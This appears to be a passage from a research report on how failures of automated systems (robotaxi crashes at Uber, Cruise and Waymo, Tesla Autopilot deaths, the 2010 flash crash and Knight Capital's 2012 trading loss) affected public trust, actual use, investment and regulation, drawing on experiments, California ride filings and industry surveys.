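People can be lenient towards a company and suspicious of other AI systems at the same time. Srinivasan and Abi measured opinions of the company at fault, while Longoni and colleagues asked about an algorithm used elsewhere. Believing that an algorithm has no control over its mistakes may lead someone both to excuse it and to expect similar algorithms to make the same mistakes.

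In Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, participants who read about Ezal the AI thought it less likely to behave immorally again than participants who read about Ezal the human did (5.17 versus 5.58), but only the AI's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group. The paper reports that people judged the chatbot more harshly than the human in the first experiment, but its averages show the opposite (4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human).

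This combination would discourage safety spending, because mild blame lowers the firm's own loss *L* in the safety-budget model. A developer whose system failed might even gain on its competitors if the public forgave it but distrusted them, though none of these experiments measured both effects among rival companies.

How the press describes a failure could affect how much people distrust other AI systems. In an experiment with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same miscalculated government benefits to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the likelihood of another failure at 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand. Those who read about a brand mostly assumed that people had made the decisions. Headlines that name the company may therefore harm its competitors less than headlines that blame the failure on "AI". But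 the experiment only covered government benefits, and readers of a story about a well-known AI company are unlikely to assume that humans were to blame.

### Putting a person in charge

News of a failure may also change how much people want an AI system to do alone. Longoni and colleagues told 304 participants that an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most disability payments wrong, and then described a plan for Ohio. Participants rated the likelihood of wrong calculations at 5.39 if an algorithm would make the final decision. The rating was 4.30 if the algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, about the same as for a person working alone (4.60). This suggests that a failure elsewhere may lead people to insist that a human approve what an AI system does, rather than to reject AI. Adoption could then continue, but with less autonomy for the systems.

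Srinivasan and Abi got a different result when they tested what a company should promise after a failure. Participants who read that an algorithm had caused the Fiat Chrysler defect rated the company at 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers and 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision. Those who read that employees had caused it rated the company higher for promising supervision by managers (4.63) than by technology (4.15). People seem to have wanted a remedy that matched the cause. The two results can both be right, because these participants were rating a company that had already failed rather than predicting errors in an organisation with a clean record.

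Srinivasan and Abi advise companies to publicise technological supervision, not human supervision, after an algorithm fails. Participants in the experiment had no information about which kind would prevent more defects. The company's rating depended on which kind it promised, regardless of the effect on safety, as we would expect from the ethics-washing argument.

### From opinions to use

Longoni and colleagues came closest to measuring adoption when they asked people whether they would apply for a public service after news of a failure elsewhere, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). For disability benefits, the average was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. Among parents and pregnant women asked about cash assistance for families, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. For help with complaints against financial companies, they were 4.36 and 3.56. News of an algorithm's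 failure made people more hesitant than news of a person's in all three cases, but for both kinds of benefit the average answer stayed on the likely side of the midpoint.

Trust seems to fall further than willingness to use a service. In another of their experiments, participants read that an algorithm or a person working for a Pennsylvania police department had failed to prevent child abuse. Participants' trust in a Rhode Island department averaged 2.52 when both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 when both used a person. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the gaps in willingness to apply, which ranged from 0.5 to about 1. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone who needs money for their children has a reason to apply even if they distrust the algorithm, and a programmer with a deadline probably has a similar reason to use an AI agent.

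The people whose trust falls most may matter least to sales, because people who are uncomfortable with new technology are less likely to have been customers. Longoni and colleagues asked 400 participants how uncomfortable they were with new technology, on a scale from 1 to 5, before telling them about a failure. Only those who scored above about 3.2 were significantly more suspicious of a second algorithm than of a second person.

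Experiments on advice, which let people choose what to rely on, have found stronger reactions. Longoni and colleagues report that people who see an algorithm make a mistake reduce their reliance on it more than they would for a human adviser. Srinivasan and Abi add that people keep this preference for humans even when it leads to worse results. The drop in reliance did not occur in a study where the algorithm could learn. This is hard to reconcile with the Twitter experiment, where people did not treat the company leniently if its system learned from data. Perhaps people hold a system more responsible for a mistake if it can learn, but also expect it to improve. If so, the mistake would hurt the developer's image more than its sales.

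None of these results shows how long a drop in trust lasts, because participants read a short text and answered questions in the same sitting. Manoli and colleagues leave retesting people after weeks or months to future research. A drop that fades within days would hardly affect a year's revenue for most products, but it could still matter if a customer was about to sign a contract or a regulator was about to decide on a permit.

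The experiments also made participants pay attention to a single story. Many were Americans answering online surveys, in some cases for 35 cents, and the researchers told them exactly who or what had failed. Even so, Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of their recruits for failing checks such as whether the assistant was an AI or a human. People who see a real failure while scrolling through the news will often miss such details. Regular users also have their own experience of the product working, which the participants lacked.

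Opinion polls can follow attitudes over months or years, but they too record what people say. A person who tells a pollster that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car may live in a city that has none, in which case no company has lost a passenger. Many people also have no say in whether they deal with AI. Longoni and colleagues point out that citizens can't choose whether a person or an algorithm calculates their unemployment benefits. An employee whose company has bought a coding agent may be in much the same position, and could use it more even as their trust in it falls.

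## Did crashes reduce the use of self-driving cars?

California requires companies that run robotaxis, self-driving cars that people hail like taxis, to report their rides every quarter. These reports make it possible to compare what people say after a failure with what they do. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all had widely reported failures. Uber and Cruise no longer develop robotaxis, while Waymo carried more passengers in California in September 2026 than in any earlier month. There is no good evidence that frightened passengers caused a lasting fall in use for any of the three. The largest falls came when a company, a regulator or an owner withdrew the service.

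### Uber and the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Uber stopped its tests in every city, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Toyota, whose cars were not involved, paused some of its own tests on American roads. Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads in December, with a few cars in Pittsburgh.

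Uber had few self-driving passengers to lose after the crash, and its ordinary business, with human drivers, kept growing. Uber reported in its 2019 prospectus that it completed 5.2 billion trips in 2018, including meal deliveries, up from 3.7 billion in 2017.

In April 2019, 13 months after the death, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber still gave the unit up in December 2020. It handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, and also invested $400 million in Aurora in exchange for shares, so the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) is right to put the word "sold" in quotation marks.

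Uber's finances explain this sale better than the crash does. Uber spent $457 million on self-driving cars and similar projects in 2018, profits were years away, and in 2020 the pandemic left its ordinary cars with few passengers. The crash may have contributed by stopping the unit's road testing for nine months, but investors already knew about the crash when they agreed on a price in 2019.

### Cruise: the crash or the cost?

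General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, lost its passengers much more suddenly. California fully approved Cruise's and Waymo's driverless taxi services in San Francisco in August 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

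On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars on public roads, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

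The state suspended Cruise's service 22 days after the crash, so the case shows very little about whether passengers would have stopped using it.

General Motors put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, by which time Cruise had resumed testing with people at the wheel. But in December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

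There is good evidence that cost mattered. General Motors reported a loss of $2.7 billion on Cruise for 2023, though nothing had gone badly wrong for nine months of that year. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, without a scandal comparable to Cruise's. The next month Christopher Hohn, whose fund TCI owned shares in Alphabet, wrote in a letter to Alphabet's chief executive, quoted by Road to Autonomy, that enthusiasm for self-driving cars had "collapsed".

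But the crash also raised the cost. If a company loses $2 billion a year until it has enough paying passengers, an accident that delays it by 18 months adds $3 billion to its losses. Cruise spent 2024 rebuilding a test programme while Waymo opened in Los Angeles, so the competition that General Motors cited was partly a consequence of the crash. The crash probably brought forward General Motors' decision to stop, perhaps by years. But the whole $10 billion shouldn't be attributed to the crash, because an owner worried about cost might have stopped anyway.

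General Motors did not stop automating its cars. It moved the work to driver assistance, where a person stays responsible for the car.

### Did Cruise's failure hurt or help Waymo?

Waymo's rides in California seem to have grown in late 2023, which suggests that the public didn't blame robotaxis in general. Awad Abdelhalim, a transport researcher at MIT, used the state's data to count 13.79 million Waymo rides there from August 2023 to December 2025. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the same data, gives monthly figures from December 2023 onwards. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 164,000 rides for August to November 2023, or 41,000 a month on average. Waymo gave 72,595 rides in December, the second full month after Cruise stopped.

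Rides then hardly grew for two months, and reached 92,002 in April 2024. By August they had passed 312,000. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, links this surge, with growth of up to 50% in a month, to the opening in Los Angeles and the end of the waiting list in San Francisco. The waiting list shows that half a year after the Cruise crash, more people wanted to ride in a driverless car than Waymo would accept. Some others may have been too frightened to join the list, but their absence could not have reduced Waymo's rides while the list lasted.

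State officials didn't hold Cruise's conduct against Waymo for long either. The DMV allowed Waymo to expand into parts of Los Angeles on 11 January 2024, eleven weeks after it suspended Cruise. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, approved the passenger service on 1 March, and the commission confirmed the approval in June after opponents asked for a review. The dates are from the commission's decision, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

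Investors also treated the two companies differently. Waymo announced in October 2024 that it had raised $5.6 billion, and in February 2026 that it had raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, led the first of these rounds, so the money is only partly evidence of what outside investors thought. The 2026 round also came before that year's freeway failures.

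Cruise's exit probably helped Waymo in the longer run by removing a competitor. In August 2026 Waymo was still the only company running a paid driverless service in California, according to Road to Autonomy. How much the exit helped is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many of the people who joined Waymo in 2024 would have chosen Cruise. Most of Waymo's growth came when it admitted more people and opened in more places, and it could have done both with Cruise still in the market.

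In experiments, distrust of one AI system spread to others, but there is no clear sign of this in these ride figures, perhaps because most of the people whose trust fell were not customers.

### Waymo's failures in 2026

Waymo has since had failures of its own, but it kept most of its service running, so its passengers could choose whether to keep riding. Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*, and state filings show that 10.5 million of these were in California.

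In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking streets. Waymo's rides per day in California were about 4% lower that month than in November, but by January they were slightly above the November level. Holidays could explain as much of the drop and recovery as the power cut.

The more serious failures happened on freeways, where Waymo had started carrying Californian passengers in November 2025. In April and May 2026 its cars repeatedly drove past closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Around 21 May Waymo stopped freeway rides in all four areas that had them, which did not affect rides on city streets. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes the company as saying it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software".

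In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the same fault, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This recall was separate from the one of about 3,800 cars that Carrier Management (2026) reported in May.

The table gives Waymo's rides per week in California, worked out from the state's monthly totals. July and August are combined.

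| Period | Rides a week | State of the service |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 237,000 | No freeway rides yet |
| April 2026 | 330,000 | Freeway rides available |
| May 2026 | 329,000 | Freeway rides stop around 21 May |
| June 2026 | 315,000 | No freeway rides, recall announced |
| July and August 2026 | 288,000 | Freeway rides return gradually from the end of July |
| September 2026 | 357,000 | Freeway rides back, larger area approved |

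Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. But in the preceding months, from June to August, it gave about 440,000 fewer rides than it would have at April's rate, a shortfall of about 10%.

Growth slowed before the freeway failures. From December 2025 to May 2026, monthly rides rose by 16%, compared with 62% over the same months a year earlier. Anyone who expected the earlier pace to continue would therefore have wrongly blamed the failures for a shortfall that already existed.

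### Why the summer dip looks like less supply

Waymo stopped offering freeway rides, and the June figures look much as they would if people had lost those rides and kept using the others. California's filings count miles driven with a passenger separately from other miles. Between April and June, Waymo lost about 2,200 rides a day and about 11,300 miles a day with a passenger aboard. The lost rides would therefore have averaged about 5 miles, compared with 3.9 miles for a typical ride in April. Freeway trips tend to be long, so a freeway closure should produce roughly this pattern. A general fear of Waymo's cars would have reduced short trips across town as well.

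The cars were also about as busy in June as in April. They waited about 17 minutes between rides in both months, and in June they drove about 3% fewer miles a day with no ride assigned. If passengers had stayed away while Waymo kept the same number of cars on the road, the cars should have waited longer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Waymo could have sent out fewer cars if it expected fewer passengers.

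In June 2025 Waymo suspended its service in Los Angeles during civil unrest, and its rides in California fell by a third, from 875,592 to 583,262. That drop was certainly caused by a cut in supply, and rides were back above May's level by August. Rides also recovered quickly in 2026, once freeway trips returned.

State procedure also held back supply by delaying Waymo's expansion. In January 2026 Waymo asked for permission to carry passengers in much more of California and to use a new car, the Ojai. The commission's staff approved the request on 14 August. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that the delay was slowing the company's expansion. Public failures may have played a small part in the delay. San Diego's transit agency had protested against the request, citing the power cut in San Francisco, and in May the staff asked Waymo how it would protect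 passengers during major disruptions. But the staff rejected the protest because road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and most of the seven months passed before they asked Waymo the question or after it answered.

### What the ride data cannot settle

The freeway closure explains the drop in rides in June better than it explains what happened in July and August. Freeway rides were unavailable throughout June, yet total rides fell another 9% afterwards. Some freeway rides had returned by August, so something else must have changed.

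The recall in mid-June may have frightened passengers. The timing fits, and so does the increase in empty driving in the third quarter, when miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50% and the share of all miles with no passenger aboard rose to nearly 48%, from 41% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though Waymo may also have been preparing new areas or spreading its cars inefficiently while the freeways were only partly open.

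If fear caused the drop in rides in July and August, it didn't last. Rides in September were 24% above the rate for those two months, although the recall was still recent and Waymo's cars were still known for driving into roadworks. Rides fell by 3% from the second quarter to the third, but the average ride lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, so the total distance driven with a passenger aboard rose by about 5%.

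Summer may be a quiet season for robotaxis. There is no normal summer to compare with, because Waymo was opening to new customers in 2024 and recovering from the Los Angeles shutdown in 2025.

Part of the dip could come from how rides are counted. Waymo began carrying passengers in the Ojai in June 2026 but could not charge for those rides in California until the August approval. Companies report free pilot services separately from paid ones, and Platform Aeronaut marks its totals for every month of early 2026 as partial because the figures in at least one filing are hidden. If passengers switched to the Ojai in July, while it was free, their rides may have dropped out of the published totals and returned in September, when Waymo could charge for them. Pilot filings made up only about 1% of the records in the second quarter, which suggests a small effect, but the Ojai only began carrying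 passengers in the last month of that quarter.

The number of rides people requested would be better evidence than the number they took, because a drop in requests during a scandal would suggest that people had become less willing to ride. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5%. However, this measure also misses some kinds of shortage. Waymo closed all of Los Angeles for part of June 2025 but still fulfilled 95.0% of requests in the second quarter, probably because people can't request a ride where the app doesn't offer one. Similarly, someone who sees that a trip to the airport will take an hour on city streets may never request it.

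Ride counts for each neighbourhood could help. If rides fell only in neighbourhoods near freeways, the closure would be the likely cause, and if they fell everywhere, fear would be more plausible. But California blacks out these counts in the data it publishes, and companies claim that much of this information is confidential. In January 2026 Waymo agreed to release some data on stopped cars that it had first tried to keep secret, but said it was not giving up its claims that similar data in its quarterly reports is confidential.

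### The November ban

Waymo's software changes did not solve the freeway problem. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car in San Francisco tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

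California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Most of the 15 metropolitan areas with driverless Waymo rides (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) already had no freeway service. The company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Most use of its cars continued, and it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

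The ban may give Waymo a stronger incentive to fix the problem than its passengers do. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and passengers had returned in record numbers after the similar ones in spring. The DMV still banned part of the service, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

It is less clear whether the ban is expensive enough. Cruise lost its whole driverless service, but Waymo can still earn money in every city where it operates. Waymo had also expanded its freeway service after the spring failures, adding Austin, which was not among its freeway cities in May. Its remote staff helped its cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter, the same rate as in the second, so by that measure the company did not respond to the spring failures by giving people a larger role in the driving. Reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, although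 the cars drove 18% further. These are mostly minor contacts, and the fall does not show that Waymo spent more on safety.

The ridership figures for the last quarter of 2026 will give a second chance to separate the effect of fear from the effect of lost service. The best comparison would be with cities such as Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver, where Waymo had never offered freeway rides, so the freeway ban would be unlikely to explain a fall after the video spread. California's total will be harder to interpret. Road to Autonomy's August forecast of more than 2 million paid rides a month in the state by early 2027 assumed that the freeways would stay open.

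### Tesla's crashes and sales

Tesla has had many publicised crashes involving Autopilot, and its sales were growing when most of them happened. A driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016 when his car hit a truck, and another died in California in March 2018. Tesla delivered about 76,000 cars in 2016, 245,000 in 2018 and 1.8 million in 2023.

This growth is weak evidence that buyers ignored the crashes. Tesla introduced a much cheaper car in 2017, and people buy its cars for reasons unrelated to Autopilot. The fall in its sales in 2024 and 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because it coincided with stronger competition and anger at the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk.

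Data on how often owners switch the system on would be more useful than sales data. Tesla has published running totals of miles driven with its more advanced system, but these can only rise. Showing whether owners became more cautious after a crash would require data on the same owners before and after it.

California's ride reports don't supply the missing information. Tesla's Bay Area ride service has an employee in the driver's seat and operates under the same kind of permit as a limousine company. That permit doesn't require Tesla to publish the data that Waymo must.

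## Did trading failures reduce automated trading?

Automated trading has a longer record than robotaxis, and two of its failures became famous. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. High-frequency trading, the fastest kind of automated trading, shrank between 2009 and 2012, but falling profits explain the decline better than fear of failures does. Safety controls spread during the same years, although regulators and the industry had started work on them before the flash crash.

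### What trading programs do

In automated trading, a computer program makes some or all of the decisions about what to trade, how much, when and at what price. Some programs only carry out a person's decision. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares may use one to sell them in small lots, to avoid pushing the price down. High-frequency traders leave more to the program, which makes many small trades and earns a tiny profit on each. It might keep offering to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, or buy shares in New York moments after a related contract rises in Chicago.

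The first order to reach the exchange usually gets the trade, so firms compete on speed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) describes firms that put their computers next to the exchange's because every 100 miles of distance added about a thousandth of a second to an order's travel time. It cites an estimate by the research firm TABB Group that algorithms' share of US stock trading grew from 30% in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. The New York Stock Exchange had traded mostly by hand until October 2006, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

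Safety checks also slow trading systems, which gives firms a reason to remove them. The futures broker MF Global had dropped some trading limits to speed up its system before a rogue trader there lost $141.5 million in February 2008.

### The flash crash

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company had set its program to sell, at any price, 9% of the volume the market had traded in the previous minute, so the program sold faster when trading sped up.

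High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 of them, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's system then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling because no trading pause applied to them across all the exchanges. Procter & Gamble, which had opened at $61.91, fell to $39.37, according to The Trade. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, reported that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 p.m., and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

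It was hard to know whom to blame. Many news outlets named Waddell & Reed as the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported the company's reply that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. Critics blamed high-frequency traders, but Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade in the contract, found that those traders reacted to price changes during the crash as they had on the three days before. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb a sell order for 75,000.

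### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight alone was responsible for its failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold, so that it would stop when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in its software, but left the rest of Power Peg on its servers and did not retest it.

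In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the switch that had once started an older function called Power Peg. A technician copied the software to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

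When trading began, the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should. While handling 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

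Knight's share price fell by about three-quarters in two days, which cut its market value by roughly $750 million, more than the trading loss. The difference could reflect investors' expectation that Knight would lose customers, but Knight was also close to bankruptcy, and cash losses of this size are rare in event studies of AI failures. Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. In July 2013, Knight merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm.

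### Why high-frequency trading shrank

TABB Group, Rosenblatt Securities and Aite Group each estimated that high-frequency traders' share of US stock trading fell after 2009. TABB Group's figures are in Tabb (2012), *Written Testimony to the United States Senate*. Rosenblatt's are in Advanced Trading and Third Way's *The Need For Speed*, and Aite's are in Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*.

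| Research firm | Share of trading at the peak | Later share | Yearly profits, 2009 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABB Group | 61% (2009) | 51% (2012) | $7.2 billion to $1.8 billion |
| Rosenblatt Securities | Up to two-thirds (2008 to 2011) | About half (2012) | $5 billion to $1 billion |
| Aite Group | 60–65% (2009) | 48–50% | No figure |

These estimates are rough. TABB Group put the 2009 share at 73% in July of that year and soon lowered it to 70%, according to Mondo Visione. By 2012 its figure for 2009 was 61%, so its revisions for that one year exceeded the decline it reported over three years. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* noted that two newspapers had given the current share as 51% and 70% within two days. Still, all three firms found a decline. Rosenblatt estimated that high-frequency traders moved about 3.25 billion shares a day in 2009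 and 1.6 billion in 2012, a steeper drop than in their share of the market.

The timing of the fall does not match the failures well. Rosenblatt counts 2010 and 2011 among the peak years, although the flash crash happened in May 2010. Knight's failure came only seven weeks before Tabb testified, too late to explain much of the fall.

High-frequency traders' average profit per share halved between 2009 and 2012, from about a tenth of a cent to a twentieth. This also suggests that the failures did not frighten firms into leaving, since those that stayed would have had fewer competitors and should have earned more per share. Third Way, a think tank, says the business had become more competitive. Calmer markets may also have reduced profits, because high-frequency traders tend to earn more when prices are volatile, and prices were less volatile in 2012 than in 2009, just after the financial crisis.

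Many high-frequency firms trade only their own money, so they have no customers to lose. They decide whether to use a trading program based on whether it makes a profit, and Knight's loss did not make other firms' programs less profitable.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that three of Knight's customers, the online brokers TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, temporarily stopped sending it orders. Professional customers can do this within minutes. But TD Ameritrade was one of the investors who rescued Knight, presumably because it wanted Knight's service to continue. According to the SEC, Knight generally handled about 10% of US share trading throughout 2011 and 2012, a period that includes the five months after the failure.

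The decline of high-frequency trading did not bring back trading by hand. Tabb told the Senate that virtually all share trading in the US was automated, even the 100-share orders that individuals place online. In futures markets, 96% of trading was electronic by 2020, although that figure includes orders that people enter on a screen.

### Did ordinary investors leave?

Money flowed out of share funds in each of the roughly 17 weeks after the flash crash. Financial Planning's *Flash Crash Fueling Equity Fund Withdrawals* put the total at more than $50 billion. Then-SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a speech that brokers had told the agency their individual customers were pulling back, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*.

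The figures don't fully support the headline in Financial Planning. Schapiro acknowledged that investors could have many reasons to leave, and the Press Herald reported that they had been moving money from share funds to bond funds for much of the year. The economic recovery also seemed to be stalling, and Europe had a debt crisis. A better test would compare funds whose investors had heard a lot about the crash with funds whose investors had heard little, but investors in all the funds would have seen the same headlines.

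Confidence in the market clearly fell. In TABB Group's surveys of people who worked in or supplied the industry, 15% rated their confidence as poor or very poor after the flash crash, and 34% did so two weeks after Knight's failure. Nasdaq had also mishandled Facebook's first day of trading between those two events. Tabb doubted that the loss of confidence explained the long fall in share ownership and trading, and listed other causes such as low interest rates, new banking rules and the retirement of the baby boomers.

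Investors who distrusted trading programs also had no way to avoid them short of giving up shares altogether, since almost all shares traded electronically. Withdrawals from share funds could therefore make it harder for companies to raise money while leaving trading just as automated.

### The rules that followed

The SEC proposed the most relevant rule on 13 January 2010, before the flash crash. The rule would ban "naked access", in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. The final Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted that November, requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The crash may have made the rule easier to pass.

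The futures industry had also acted before the crash. Its trade body, the FIA, made its first recommendations on controlling market access a month earlier, in April 2010, according to a letter from the group.

Other rules do seem to be responses to the crash. In a speech, Schapiro recalled that she summoned the heads of the exchanges within days. The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares the following month. Price bands, which stop a share from trading too far from its recent price, only took effect in April 2013, almost three years after the crash. The plan gave a share 15 seconds at the edge of its band to recover before a pause began. According to the ICI, which represents investment funds, Schapiro said the plan would have made a "real difference" in the flash crash. In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which makes exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading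 venues test their systems and report serious faults. It did not cover ordinary brokers' order systems like the one that failed at Knight.

The outcome was different in futures markets. *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says the flash crash and Knight's failure led the futures regulator, the CFTC, to review the industry's controls in 2013. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed requirements for trading firms, brokers and exchanges. The industry objected, especially to a provision that would have let the CFTC demand a firm's source code without a subpoena. In 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to drop the proposal, and it proposed broad principles for exchanges instead.

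### Fear of losses or fear of the regulator?

Knight's failure happened even though the firm had both a strong financial incentive and a legal duty to prevent it. One morning of bad trades could destroy the firm, and the Market Access Rule had applied to it for more than a year.

The rule seems to have produced more paperwork than safety at Knight. Compliance staff listed Knight's existing controls, checked that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule. They did not ask what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. One account that filled with unwanted shares on 1 August had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Tabb told senators that firms had never implemented the rule as written, because doing so was "next to impossible".

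Knight had also received a relatively inexpensive warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but it did not review its other systems.

In the safety-budget model, a firm with so much to lose should spend heavily on prevention, particularly when prevention is cheap. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight's managers probably didn't require this check because they didn't know the danger existed, not because they had weighed its cost against $460 million. If so, a larger possible loss would not have changed their decision, though an inspector who asked the right question might have.

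Knight paid $12 million, the first fine under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013). The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the market. Under the settlement, Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, which may have done more for safety than the fine.

In 2012 Chicago Fed researchers interviewed people at more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and suppliers. Two-thirds of the firms that traded their own money had experienced at least one runaway algorithm, as had every exchange they interviewed. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to make them faster. One firm had added checks after a runaway algorithm, but a bug in the fix caused a second.

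By late 2013, the industry was reporting much wider use of trading controls. The FIA (2014) surveyed 26 trading firms, and all of them said they limited the size of orders and had a way to stop a program that kept repeating the same trade. All nine brokers in a second survey had a kill switch or some other way to stop orders. The FIA (2019) reported that voluntary controls rose steadily across surveys in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2018.

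The FIA had an interest in this result. It ran the 2013 surveys for its reply to the CFTC, and in 2017 its president was still arguing against detailed rules, saying that good practice was already widespread (FIA 2017). The survey answers don't contradict the Chicago Fed's findings, because a firm can have a control and still switch it off for its fastest strategies.

Still, futures firms had no equivalent of the SEC's Market Access Rule, so their controls suggest that a firm's own possible losses do matter. Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, relied on this argument when the agency dropped its proposal, writing in the Federal Register (2020) that exchanges have "the incentive and the ability" to deal with the risks. But the CFTC had tightened its rules for futures brokers in 2012, and from 2013 the whole industry knew that stricter ones might follow. As with the nuclear operators after Three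 Mile Island, it is hard to say how much of the voluntary work would have happened without that threat. A survey from after 2020, when the threat had receded, would be a better test.

Competition for speed gives firms a reason to want common rules. If only one firm adds a check, it loses trades to faster rivals, but a check on the exchange's computers slows every firm equally. People at every kind of firm told the Chicago Fed that they wanted regulators to set standards and monitor compliance.

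Tabb instead wanted to ban exchanges from cancelling mistaken trades, so that firms would bear more of the losses. The cancellations after the flash crash protected investors who had sold at absurd prices, but they also spared firms some of the cost of their errors. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only a handful of shares, so Knight bore nearly the full cost of its mistake.

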